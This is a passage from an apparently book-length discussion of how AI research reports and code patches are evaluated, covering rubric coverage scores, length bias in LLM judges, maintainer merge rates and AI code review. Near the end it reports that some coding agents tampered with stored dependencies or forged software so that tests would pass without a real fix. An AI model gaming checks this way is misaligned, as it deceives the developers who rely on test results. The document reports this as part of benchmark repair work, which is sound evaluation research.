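The research tools that Han and colleagues tested scored between 4.2 and 4.8 on request fulfilment and between 7.1 and 7.5 on format and style. Request fulfilment was low partly because the reports were particularly weak on scope, often failing to say what they covered and left out. That is less serious than answering the wrong question. Searching the web also seemed to make request fulfilment worse. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.08 when it reasoned without searching, 4.57 when it could search and 4.51 as a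 full research tool. Han and colleagues suspect that a mass of outside information can blur the problem a report should address. The Halden market report would be an extreme example of this.

The researchers also tested what helps a judge agree with people. Specialists had written guidance for each task, listing what an adequate report must contain. Two experts rated each of 45 reports, and five LLM judges graded the same reports under four conditions:

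| What the judge received | Agreement with experts on pairs of reports |
|---|---|
| A request for an overall judgment | 68% |
| The general dimensions as well | 77% |
| The detailed rubric items as well | 76% |
| The guidance for the task as well | 84% |

The detailed items brought no improvement over the general dimensions. The largest gains came from naming the dimensions and telling the judge what the specific task required. The guidance also made the five judges more consistent, raising Krippendorff's alpha from 0.33 to 0.55. These results fit the largest category of errors in DeepResearch RewardBench, where the judges could read the reports well enough but did not know what the rubric writers considered important.

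### Why professionals reject AI work

The evidence so far concerns essays, but people also ask AI systems for spreadsheets, presentations and legal documents. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared AI deliverables with a human one. The graders had the request and its files, but the deliverables were not labeled as AI or human. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the graders explained their choices in writing.

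Patwardhan and colleagues sorted these explanations and found that the most common reason for preferring the human's work was that the AI system had not fully followed the instructions. This was the leading reason for Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. GPT-5 had the fewest failures of this kind and lost mainly because of formatting. All four models sometimes invented data or miscalculated, but false content was not the leading reason for any of them.

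Not every failure to follow instructions should count as an error of framing. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and did not deliver it, or used the wrong format, which takes no subtle judgment to notice. They also ignored data in the files supplied, which is much closer to what happened with Halden's delivery records. The categories also overlap. The researchers gave each explanation a single label, so a deliverable with a false figure and a missing section counted only once. Elsewhere they describe GPT-5's strength in "accuracy" as including careful attention to instructions.

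Many of the rejected deliverables were still usable. Additional experts reviewed the cases that GPT-5 had lost. In nearly half of their ratings, they judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's, and in another 23% they judged it better. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including about 3% rated catastrophic.

The original graders often disagreed too. The researchers scored each verdict H as 1 for the AI system, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and defined the agreement between two graders as the average of

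1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an expert and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed 66% of the time. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, and at that rate two graders would agree by chance about 52% of the time, ignoring ties. The experts did better than that, but a single expert's verdict on a single deliverable is not very reliable, even after an hour's work.

These graders had two advantages over the manager in the Halden case. They could compare the work with a competent human's work on the same task, and most of the requests were clear, with graders rating 89% of the tasks as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried shorter requests, which averaged 42% of the original length and left out details such as where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these and had particular trouble working out the missing context.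 The manager's request was shorter still and did not mention late deliveries.

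## Whether graders reward coverage over a clear answer

The market report on Halden is longer than the half page of advice, makes more points and makes fewer firm recommendations. A grader could prefer the report for any of these reasons, and the remedy depends on which. If graders like long answers, a word limit would help. If they count points, what they count has to change. If they distrust firm recommendations, neither change will do much.

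### Telling the three preferences apart

Researchers can separate these preferences by comparing outputs that differ in only one respect. To test for a preference for length, they could pad an answer without adding information. A grader who doesn't favor length would rate the two versions equally, or choose the shorter one because it takes less time to read.

One could test whether graders prefer coverage by keeping the length the same and varying the number of relevant points. For example, one page might make four points and another page on the same topic nine, with no recommendation in either. A grader who chooses the page with nine points shows a preference for coverage, which may be reasonable.

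To test how graders treat commitment, an evaluator could show them two answers of the same length that make the same points. One would end by advising against renewal, and the other by saying that the company must weigh the factors for itself. A grader who regularly chose the second answer would be favouring a lack of commitment.

Testing the conflict that matters most to the manager also requires comparing a page that makes the decisive point and few others with a page that makes every point except the decisive one. Even a grader who doesn't favor padding or hedging could choose the wrong page by giving every point equal weight.

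### How a coverage score treats the decisive point

Some benchmarks grade reports largely by coverage, and their preference follows from arithmetic. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ResearcherBench*, collected 65 questions about AI from laboratory discussions, interviews and forums. For each question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted key insights from background material, and experts checked and supplemented them. Annotators trained in AI turned the insights into rubric items and gave each item a weight for its importance. An LLM judge then decides whether a report covers each item. *Autorubric* (2026), a paper on software for rubric-based grading, gives the score as

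coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of item i, and cᵢ is 1 if the report covers the item and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark has 931 items, or about 14 per question.

Suppose a rubric for the Halden request has nine ordinary points of weight 1, such as the size of the market and the price of cardboard. It also has one decisive point of weight w, which is that Halden's late deliveries stopped the packing line. Report A makes the decisive point and four ordinary ones. Report B makes all nine ordinary points and omits the decisive one. Their scores are

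A = (4 + w) / (9 + w) and B = 9 / (9 + w).

A scores higher than B only if w is greater than 5. If the rubric's author considers the decisive point three times as important as any other and sets w to 3, A scores 0.58 and B scores 0.75. B scores higher even though it doesn't help the manager and the rubric gives the decisive point extra weight.

In general, the decisive point has to outweigh all the ordinary points that B makes and A doesn't, so adding ordinary points to the rubric tends to raise the weight the decisive point needs. Weights that large may be uncommon. In the disputed comparison about distillation that Liu and colleagues describe, the three items that decided which report won had an average weight of 2, the same as the rubric's overall average.

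Partial credit can make the problem worse. Suppose B says that prompt delivery matters in packaging but doesn't look at Halden's record, and the grader gives B half marks for the decisive point. B's score becomes (9 + w/2) / (9 + w), so A now wins only if w is greater than 10.

The formula also gives no separate credit for committing to an answer. A report could make all ten points, recommend nothing and still score 1, unless the rubric includes the recommendation as an item. The formula doesn't deduct for length either, so another paragraph can raise the score but will seldom lower it.

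A word limit doesn't necessarily correct this. Suppose the decisive point has a weight of 3 and takes 200 words, because establishing it means going through the delivery records, while each ordinary point has a weight of 1 and takes 40 words. A 400-word report can include all nine ordinary points for a total weight of 9, or the decisive point and five ordinary ones for a total of 8. A system trained to maximise coverage would learn to leave out the delivery records.

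### Coverage as the main target

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes coverage the main target because factuality checks cannot penalise a report for what it omits. The same remedy, checking a report against a list of expected points, helped with clinical notes.

The benchmark starts from 48 Wikipedia articles. The researchers followed links from each article for up to three steps and arranged the results as a tree of related topics. Each of the 144 test cases uses ten branches of a tree. A language model uses those branches to write a broad research request and one criterion for each link. A report meets a criterion if it covers the relationship between the two linked topics. There are 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per case. The tested system sees only the request.

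The researchers compute two scores from these criteria. Breadth, B, measures how well a report covers the ten branches, and depth, D, measures how far it follows chains of related facts within them. The overall score for a case is the geometric mean,

S = √(BD).

A report with a breadth of 0.9 and a depth of 0.1 scores 0.3, whereas a plain average would give it 0.5. The formula therefore favours reports that do reasonably well on both.

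The breadth score weights the ten branches equally, so a single branch accounts for at most a tenth of it, however important its content. A focused report does better on the depth score, which gives more weight to the branches that the report develops best. But a long chain of related facts raises the depth score whether or not the chain leads to an answer.

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem with partial credit by scoring a criterion as zero when their judge marks it partially satisfied, so a passing mention gets no points. The judge's marks matched human labels well, with an average F1 of 0.893. This is good evidence that the judge can tell whether a report covers a point, but it doesn't show whether the reader needed that point.

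Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, at 57.04%. The scoring method is a sensible way to rank systems on this benchmark, because the researchers instructed the model to frame each request around broad themes. It would be a poor way to grade a reply to the manager, who asked a yes-or-no question.

Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *DR³-Eval*, built their tasks backwards from an answer. Volunteers supplied sets of real documents, images, recordings and other files. The researchers gathered web pages on the same topics and wrote each request from pages they had checked for the necessary evidence. They kept 100 of 280 candidate tasks, discarding 105 that had several plausible interpretations or no unique route to a solution, and 75 that were too easy.

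Each remaining task has a main conclusion that depends on combining the volunteer's files with evidence from the web, and the Halden request has much the same structure. Xie and colleagues grade reports on information recall, factual accuracy, citation coverage, instruction following and depth. Recall and citation coverage concern how much a report includes. Because the designers know the main conclusion in advance, they could also record how often a system reaches it, regardless of what else the report contains. This would show whether a system with high recall also tends to reach the main conclusion.

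### Padding and truncation

A rubric's preference for coverage is easy to calculate, but a judge that gives an overall verdict has to be tested. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges on two sets of paired answers. The first set had 50 pairs, each with a short answer and a version that Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded with elaboration but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The second set had 25 pairs, each with a full answer and a version that Soumik had cut at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was clearly more complete.

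The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the longer answer. The table gives the scores for a plain prompt, a prompt requiring step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt that combined reasoning with a rubric and showed each pair in both orders. The last column gives the share of truncated pairs in which the judge, given the plain prompt, correctly chose the full answer.

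| Judge | Padding, plain prompt | Padding, with reasoning | Padding, reasoning and rubric | Chose the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models tended to prefer padded answers, while GPT-4o and Claude did not. Claude chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, and GPT-4o in only two more, so neither result is good evidence that the model prefers shorter answers. When one answer was truncated, all five judges chose the full answer in nearly every pair. This result doesn't show whether the judges value completeness or just length, because either preference would lead them to choose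 the full answer.

In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik counted a preference for whichever answer was actually longer, which in those pairs was the original rather than the padded one. The tests also date from April to June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

The more elaborate prompts were meant to reduce bias, but the one with a rubric increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. The rubric lists accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Completeness and depth could both encourage a judge to credit elaboration, and no criterion covers whether the answer could have been shorter. The rubric can't be the full explanation, since asking for reasoning without it had already moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.26. Perhaps a judge that has to justify its choice can most easily point to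 things an answer contains.

The same combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% on a separate set of chatbot answers. A developer choosing a prompt by how often Claude agreed with people would therefore have adopted the one that made Claude more favourable to padding. The two results don't contradict each other, because some of the improvement came from Claude declaring fewer ties, and people may also like longer answers.

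As Soumik recounts, a 2023 study described the bias towards long answers. In 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* introduced win rates that adjust for length after a language model has compared two systems' answers. This adjustment is useful when a system wins by padding, but less so when the longer answer is also more complete, because it then has to separate the effects of length and completeness, which usually occur together.

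Controlling for length also leaves other differences in place. Liu and colleagues selected research reports of similar length, and their judges still often departed from the rubric. Formatting affected most of Soumik's judges even more than padding did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content was +0.76. Two people who compared 30 such pairs chose the formatted text only 57% of the time. A long market survey with headings and tables could therefore have an advantage over half a page of prose before a judge considers what either recommends.

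### People with and without a list

Two human evaluations from 2026 reached opposite results, apparently because the graders had different instructions. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes seven systems entered in a TREC competition to write cited reports of up to 1,024 words. Human graders compared reports from two of them. One, built on GPT-5.6, planned for coverage before researching and averaged 937 words and 28 cited sources per report. The other used the open model GLM-5 and averaged 754 words and 16 sources.

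On the first batch of 17 topics, graders gave an overall judgment and significantly preferred the GLM-5 system, although its automated coverage score was lower. On the second batch of 25 topics, graders used a list of points that a good report should contain and preferred the GPT-5.6 system. The simplest explanation is that the list led graders to judge by coverage, and that without it they valued something else, perhaps readability or a clearer answer.

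The topics also changed between batches, so the list may not be the whole cause. The reports came from different models and differed in more than coverage, and an overall preference doesn't show whether the preferred report was more decisive. Still, the first batch is good evidence that people don't always choose the report with more points. The result was also the opposite of what the developers expected. In their automated tests, the GLM-5 system had scored at most 1.47 out of 3, while their systems based on GPT-5.6 models had scored between 1.87 and 2.33.

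Zendel and colleagues found that their system's win rate varied widely with the automated judge. On the same 20 topics, it beat the organisers' reference system 17.5% of the time according to one version of GPT-5.6, 25% according to another and 45% according to a third. The judges' choices were also correlated with length. With differences this large, a single judge's result is weak evidence of what readers prefer.

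People take shortcuts too, especially when material is hard to check. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people rated answers from several language models over three rounds. They often confused separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and whether the evidence supported a claim. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-written answers with plausible citations as credible despite serious faults.

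The study doesn't isolate a preference for coverage, because each round changed both the tasks and the rating form. Oliveira and colleagues cannot say how much of the change came from harder material rather than a new form or tired evaluators. But the finding fits the experiments by Łajewska and colleagues, in which members of the public noticed missing viewpoints more easily than false statements. A reader can count an answer's viewpoints or references without opening any of the sources.

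### Hedged and confident answers

Graders can easily confuse a qualified answer with a noncommittal one. If a report advises a manager not to renew unless Halden accepts penalties for late delivery, the advice is qualified, but the manager can act on it. A report that says only that renewal may have advantages and disadvantages gives the manager nothing to act on. Graders who treat all qualifications alike would either wrongly mark down the first report or wrongly accept the second.

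LLM judges may favour cautious writing more than the people who need the results do. *DSArena* (2026), a study of AI systems for data analysis, compared users' preferences with those of LLM judges. In their written explanations, the judges favoured reports that stated confidence intervals, limitations and the conditions under which a conclusion held. According to the researchers, users reading analyses of their own problems often wanted to find the main results quickly, and clear tables and figures helped them do so.

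This suggests that a judge could give a cautious report more credit than its reader would. But a report can reach a conclusion and also state its limits, and in data analysis it often has to. The users may also have missed statistical problems that the judges noticed. The difference between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that LLM judges prefer reports without a recommendation.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *JudgeProfile*. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and had 21 LLM judges decide which response in each pair had more of each of 87 qualities. They then checked how often the response with more of a quality was also the one the dataset labelled better. A quality unrelated to the labels would score about 50%.

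| Quality | Response with more of it was labelled better |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 71.3% |
| Confidence | 65.2% |
| Assertiveness | 64.9% |
| Breadth | 64.7% |
| Depth | 64.7% |
| Qualification | 64.6% |
| Directness | 59.6% |
| Verbosity | 58.7% |
| Acknowledging limitations | 58.5% |
| Conciseness | 54.7% |
| Hedging | 54.3% |

Assertiveness predicted the better response about as well as breadth or depth did, and directness was also a positive predictor. Completeness was a stronger predictor than any of these. If graders generally rewarded coverage at the expense of a clear answer, assertive and direct responses would probably have done worse. Qualification scored almost the same as assertiveness, while hedging was only slightly better than chance. This may be because people like answers that take a position and state its limits.

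These labels mostly record human preferences. People labeled nine of the 17 datasets, which contain about two thirds of the pairs. AI systems labeled two, and benchmark designers labeled the other six, which contain 22% of the pairs. Some of the designers' labels depend on which answer is correct. The LLM judges decided only which response was more assertive or more complete, so the table does not show which responses they preferred.

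The percentages also do not isolate the effect of each quality. An assertive response may do well because it is also correct, and a broad one because it is also complete. The researchers counted a comparison only when the judge gave the same answer with the responses in either order, so each row draws on a different set of pairs. This may help explain why verbosity and conciseness both scored above 50%.

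The overall figures don't show how much the datasets differ. The more verbose response was labeled better 79% of the time in Nectar, which has AI-generated labels, but only 27% of the time in a benchmark that includes comparisons based on correctness. A developer who trained a judge on Nectar might conclude that readers want long answers. The datasets consist largely of chatbot answers, summaries and similar short responses, so they may not reflect how people judge a six-page report.

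To study the judges' own preferences, Cao and colleagues fitted a separate model to each judge's verdicts,

P(the judge prefers A) ≈ σ(b + Σ wₖdₖ).

Here dₖ is 1 if response A has more of quality k, −1 if response B does, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent answer. The weight wₖ measures how strongly that quality predicts the verdict with the other qualities held fixed. The constant b allows for a general lean towards A or B, and the function σ converts the total to a probability.

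The researchers scaled each judge's weights to an average size of 1. Across the judges, the average weight was 2.28 for following instructions, 1.29 for completeness, 0.81 for directness, 0.80 for verbosity, 0.64 for assertiveness, 0.57 for hedging, 0.38 for breadth and 0.27 for depth, the smallest of all 87 weights. These figures give only the size of each effect, so a judge could have rewarded or penalised hedging.

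The judges may still have valued depth. Deeper responses are usually more complete and informative too, and the statistical model can assign most of the influence these qualities share to just one of them. But following instructions predicted the verdicts better than any quality related to coverage, which is evidence against the idea that LLM judges mainly reward the number of points a response makes, at least for short responses.

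Judges also disagreed about which qualities mattered more even when they agreed on how the answers differed, much as the graders of the Thai bar examination did. They split 8 to 11 over two answers about exercising at home. All 19 thought one answer was more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent opinion thought the other was more insightful.

Developers can change such priorities without retraining the judge. When Cao and colleagues kept the judges' assessments of the 87 qualities but learned new weights from each dataset's labels, average agreement with the labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. In the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, a few hundred produced most of the gain. A company whose managers want firm recommendations could learn weights from the managers' choices in the same way. Those managers would need to have read the files first, because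 choices made by a manager impressed by the market survey would produce weights that favor market surveys.

### When the requester wants coverage

Sometimes the report with more points is better. Xu and colleagues include requests for literature reviews, in which omitting a line of research is a fault even if the review reaches no verdict. Similarly, a lawyer preparing to negotiate with Halden might ask for every obligation in the contract, and a confident half page on late deliveries would not meet that request. The rubric with nine ordinary points would work well here because the lawyer needs all nine.

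Short questions can call for coverage too. In one *JudgeProfile* pair, somebody asks why the second batch of pancakes browns much faster. One response says briefly that the pan is already hot. The other also covers leftover batter or oil and the type of pan, and the benchmark labels it as better. A person who has already tried lowering the heat needs those other causes, though somebody in the middle of cooking may need only the short answer.

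The value of committing to a recommendation also depends on how often it is right. Suppose an AI system picks the right supplier 60% of the time, while an experienced manager with a fair summary of the evidence does so 80% of the time. The manager is better off with the summary than with a recommendation they would simply follow. If the figures were reversed, leaving out the recommendation would lead to worse choices. A grader who sees only the finished report usually doesn't know either figure.

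A report can cover the facts and still give a clear answer if it has room for both. It could begin by advising against renewal because of the late deliveries and clause 9, and put the market survey in an appendix. It would then score well on coverage and still help the manager. The choice is harder when the report must fit on one page, or when the manager will read only one page. In that case, a rubric that gives nine market facts more weight than the late deliveries will score a page of market facts above a more useful page that explains why the manager shouldn't renew.

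## Code changes that pass the tests but miss the request

A code change can pass every automated test and still miss the request, in much the same ways as a market report without a false statement. Passing the tests is the closest equivalent in programming to making no false statements. A programmer who asks an AI system for a change usually gets back a patch, a set of lines to add, remove or replace. Code looks easier to grade than a market report because tests can show within minutes whether the program still works.

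A code change that passes the tests may remove a symptom and leave the cause. It may do something close to what the user wanted, such as adding a confirmation box before each deletion when the user asked for a way to undo one. Or it may work today but be written so awkwardly that nobody can safely change it later, when the project needs code that people can maintain for years.

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues, or problems that users reported to open-source projects. An AI agent receives an issue and the code from before the developers' fix. Its patch counts as a success if it passes the tests that came with that fix and doesn't break anything that worked before.

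### Half a fix

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch by the coding agent Trae for an issue in Django, a framework for building websites. Django's escape() function replaces characters that have a special meaning on a web page with codes. The issue was a request to change the format of these codes. Another function, urlize(), has to convert the codes back before it turns web addresses into links, so the developers updated both functions. Trae updated only escape(), but its patch passed every test because the tests checked the output of escape() and never ran urlize().

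The lines Trae changed do what the issue describes. The fault lies in what the patch leaves out, as when a summary omits a decisive point, though a user whose links stopped working would simply call it a bug. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to ask what else depends on escape(). Once someone foresees a framing error like this in code, a new test can catch it every time, in this case by running the two functions together.

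Li and colleagues look for gaps in the tests by damaging correct fixes. Their program makes a small change to the developers' patch, such as reversing a condition, and runs the existing tests. If the damaged version passes, a language model writes a new test that the real fix passes and the damaged one fails. At least one damaged version passed the existing tests in 77% of the tasks. The final 1,014 new tests, covering 211 tasks, lowered the success rates of the ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%.

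The drop is the better guide to how often agents deliver incomplete work, because many of the gaps in the tests did not let any faulty real patch pass. It could understate the rate, since most tasks got no new tests. It could also overstate it, because the new tests come from the developers' fix rather than from the issue. Li and colleagues screened out tests that depended on how the fix was written, but some may still check behaviour that nobody requested.

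### What maintainers would merge

Passing the tests is also weak evidence that a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, or merge, would want the code. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues. The maintainers came from three of the projects in the collection, and nobody told them whether a person or an AI system had written a patch. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the tests.

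The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would score 50%. Merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores after this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. These figures imply that a little over half of all attempts passed the tests, and that the maintainers would have merged between a fifth and a quarter of all attempts, or about a third after the adjustment.

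Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches, although their own projects had accepted them. They rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many rejections were probably over finishing touches on which maintainers differ. They also reviewed the patches without the automated checks they normally rely on. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. That would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 30 points, so noise in this rate can't account for the whole gap.

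The tests rarely rejected valid patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a rejected patch was valid.

METR doesn't take the result as proof that the models couldn't produce mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might have prevented many of the faults, and newer models might do better.

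### Why they said no

For each rejection the maintainers gave a main reason. Some of the reasons are errors of framing, and others could be either kind:

| Reason | What it covered | Is it an error of framing? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs | Yes, if the patch solves a different or smaller problem; an ordinary bug is closer to an error of fact |
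| Breaks other code | The patch causes failures elsewhere in the project | Usually not, unless updating that code was part of the job, as with urlize() |
| Code quality | The code is wordy or ignores the project's standards | Yes, because it works but is hard to maintain |

The news site The Decoder points out that many patches were rejected for functional failures, not style, because they passed the tests without solving the underlying problem. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing patches faulty in their main function. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them and were faulted only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models.

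Because "core functionality" combines bugs with solutions to the wrong problem, the study can't show how much of the gap comes from framing. The maintainers were also told to ignore missing tests, a common complaint, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

### AI reviewers

Coding agents now write patches faster than people can read them, so it is common to have a second model review each patch before it is merged. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how well this works. Shen and Zhang work at Trust My Bot, whose software for coding agents reviews every change this way, and Wang is an independent researcher.

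The experiment used 90 AI-written Django patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. A stronger set of tests called SWE-ABS, followed by a recheck of the labels, divided these into 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but had no access to the official fix or the internet. They were instructed to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, so the experiment doesn't cover code quality.

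At low effort, the reviewers accepted 65% to 78% of the wrong patches. High effort improved on this:

| Reviewer at high effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | $0.01 |

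The researchers estimate that about 17% of Django patches that pass the original tests are wrong. Out of 100 such patches, Opus at high effort would reject about 9 of the 17 wrong ones and about 5 of the 83 correct ones. Correct patches would make up 91% of those it accepted, compared with 83% without review.

### Wrong by which reading?

These results depend on the stronger tests correctly identifying wrong patches. SWE-ABS derives its tests from the official fix, so a test can check something that isn't in the issue. In their recheck, Shen and colleagues reclassified seven patches from wrong to correct because the failing test checked an incidental detail, such as the wording of a message, and an eighth because the test itself was broken. They reclassified three others from correct to wrong because the official fix handled an input that the patch did not.

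The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether the issue required the behaviour that each wrong patch lacked. It judged that the issue clearly required this behaviour for only 6 of the 55 patches and did not require it for 32.

| Did the issue require the tested behaviour? | Wrong patches | Opus accepted | Sonnet accepted | Haiku accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 14 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
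| No | 32 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| No test failed; the recheck found the fault | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

This table again shows acceptances at high effort. If the 32 patches don't count as wrong, Opus accepted 35% of the rest, Sonnet 39% and Haiku 48%. Opus and Sonnet caught five of the six patches that clearly broke a requirement. Six patches are far too few for a reliable rate, but the same reviewer can look careless or fairly dependable depending on how one reads the requests.

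The benefit of extra effort also becomes harder to interpret. At high effort, Opus accepted 12 fewer wrong patches than at low effort, Sonnet 9 fewer and Haiku 15 fewer, and more than half of each reduction came from the 32. The extra effort may have made the reviewers stricter about behaviour nobody had requested, as well as better at noticing departures from the request.

The classification is open to doubt. Opus alone made it after the reviews were finished, knowing the overall results, and Opus was also one of the reviewers. If Opus reads issues too narrowly, it would accept an incomplete patch as a reviewer and then classify the missing change as "not required." Omitting a change that is "not required" can also cause harm. The Django issue about escape() concerned a single function, so someone working strictly from its text might decide that it didn't call for a change to urlize(), yet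 leaving urlize() alone broke the links.

In some reviews, Opus may have approved patches because they resembled a fix it remembered from training, without checking them against the request. Given only the text of the issues, it could reproduce 67% of the lines in the official fixes that didn't appear in that text, so it had very probably seen many of the fixes in training. In reviews where memory of the fix seemed to affect the reasoning, Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in the other reviews. The remembered issues may also have been harder to review, which could explain some of the difference.

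### What the review comments were worth

The reviewers noticed more defects than their verdicts suggest. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, they accepted a wrong patch 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their written feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. They also described it in 146 rejections. They therefore described the defect in 52% of their reviews of wrong patches, but described it and rejected the patch in only 29%. As with the missing provision in the Thai bar examination, much of the disagreement was over how much a known fault should count. A developer who checks only whether the patch passed review would miss these warnings.

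The reviewers also made the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct patch 27 times, usually for reasons that were accurate but irrelevant. In 18 of those reviews, the main complaint was about a real defect that the official fix shares, and in 5 it was about a real defect outside what the issue called for. Only one complaint described a defect that didn't exist. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, rightly or wrongly, 216 supported the complaint with a demonstration, such as an input and the result it produced.

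Language models did this sorting, and no person checked it. Two of the models hardly agreed (kappa 0.20) on whether a comment went beyond the purpose of the change. No developer rated the comments for usefulness, which is separate from accuracy. A comment about a defect that the official fix shares is no reason to reject the patch, but a maintainer might be glad to open a new issue about it. A developer trying to get a small fix in before a release might consider the same comment a waste of time. To measure usefulness, researchers would need to ask the developers who received the comments, or record which comments led them to change the code.

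### Stating what the tests check

If the tests demand more than the request does, one remedy is to rewrite the request. Benchmark designers took some time to see how often this was necessary. The research group Epoch AI once estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI later found that the benchmark had fundamental design problems and that models had been exposed to its contents, and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. After a later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

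The audit found four main faults. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't specify, and some instructions left out requirements that an agent couldn't reasonably infer. Both faults cause correct patches to fail. Other tests checked too little and let incomplete patches through, and some instructions pointed agents towards the wrong behaviour. Tests that checked too little were easier for people to spot. Five experienced engineers reviewed each task and chose this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's mostly automated process found it in 4.1%.

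Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points must have come from broken tasks. The models could have earned them by submitting incomplete work that still passed the tests, or by happening to match a detail missing from the instructions.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired the collection with a rule that the instructions must state any behaviour that the official fix adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the fix achieves it. In one task, agents had to fall back on the name of an application's folder, and two of them reported the full name, "Sample.app". The hidden test expected "Sample", because the official fix removes the ".app" ending. The repaired instructions mention that removal.

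To check a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. The researchers kept the repair only if that solution passed. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Unstated requirements were the main fault in 141 of the 480 repaired or discarded tasks, and only faults in the grading set-up were more common. The engineers discarded nearly all the tasks whose tests checked too little, because they didn't write new tests. In one of these tasks, the tests for a new cache, a store of recent results, checked so little that a cache that never stored anything could pass.

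Dan and colleagues also had to deal with agents that tried to make the tests pass without fixing the program. When some agents couldn't download a fix from the internet, they altered the stored copies of other software that the tests relied on, or supplied a forged version. Neither trick shows up in the patch, so the new procedure applies each patch to a fresh copy of the project before running the tests.

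On the repaired tasks, where the instructions mention everything the tests check, the best models almost always succeed. Claude Opus 5 does so 99.4% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%.

Rewriting only the instructions loses tasks whose tests are faulty. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) revises both instructions and tests, because suitable tasks are scarce in the 13 less common programming languages it covers. One model attempts each task, another works out whether the solver or the task caused any failure, and a third adds clarifications or corrects the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 solves 81.5% of the resulting 202 tasks.

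### Grading what the developer left unsaid

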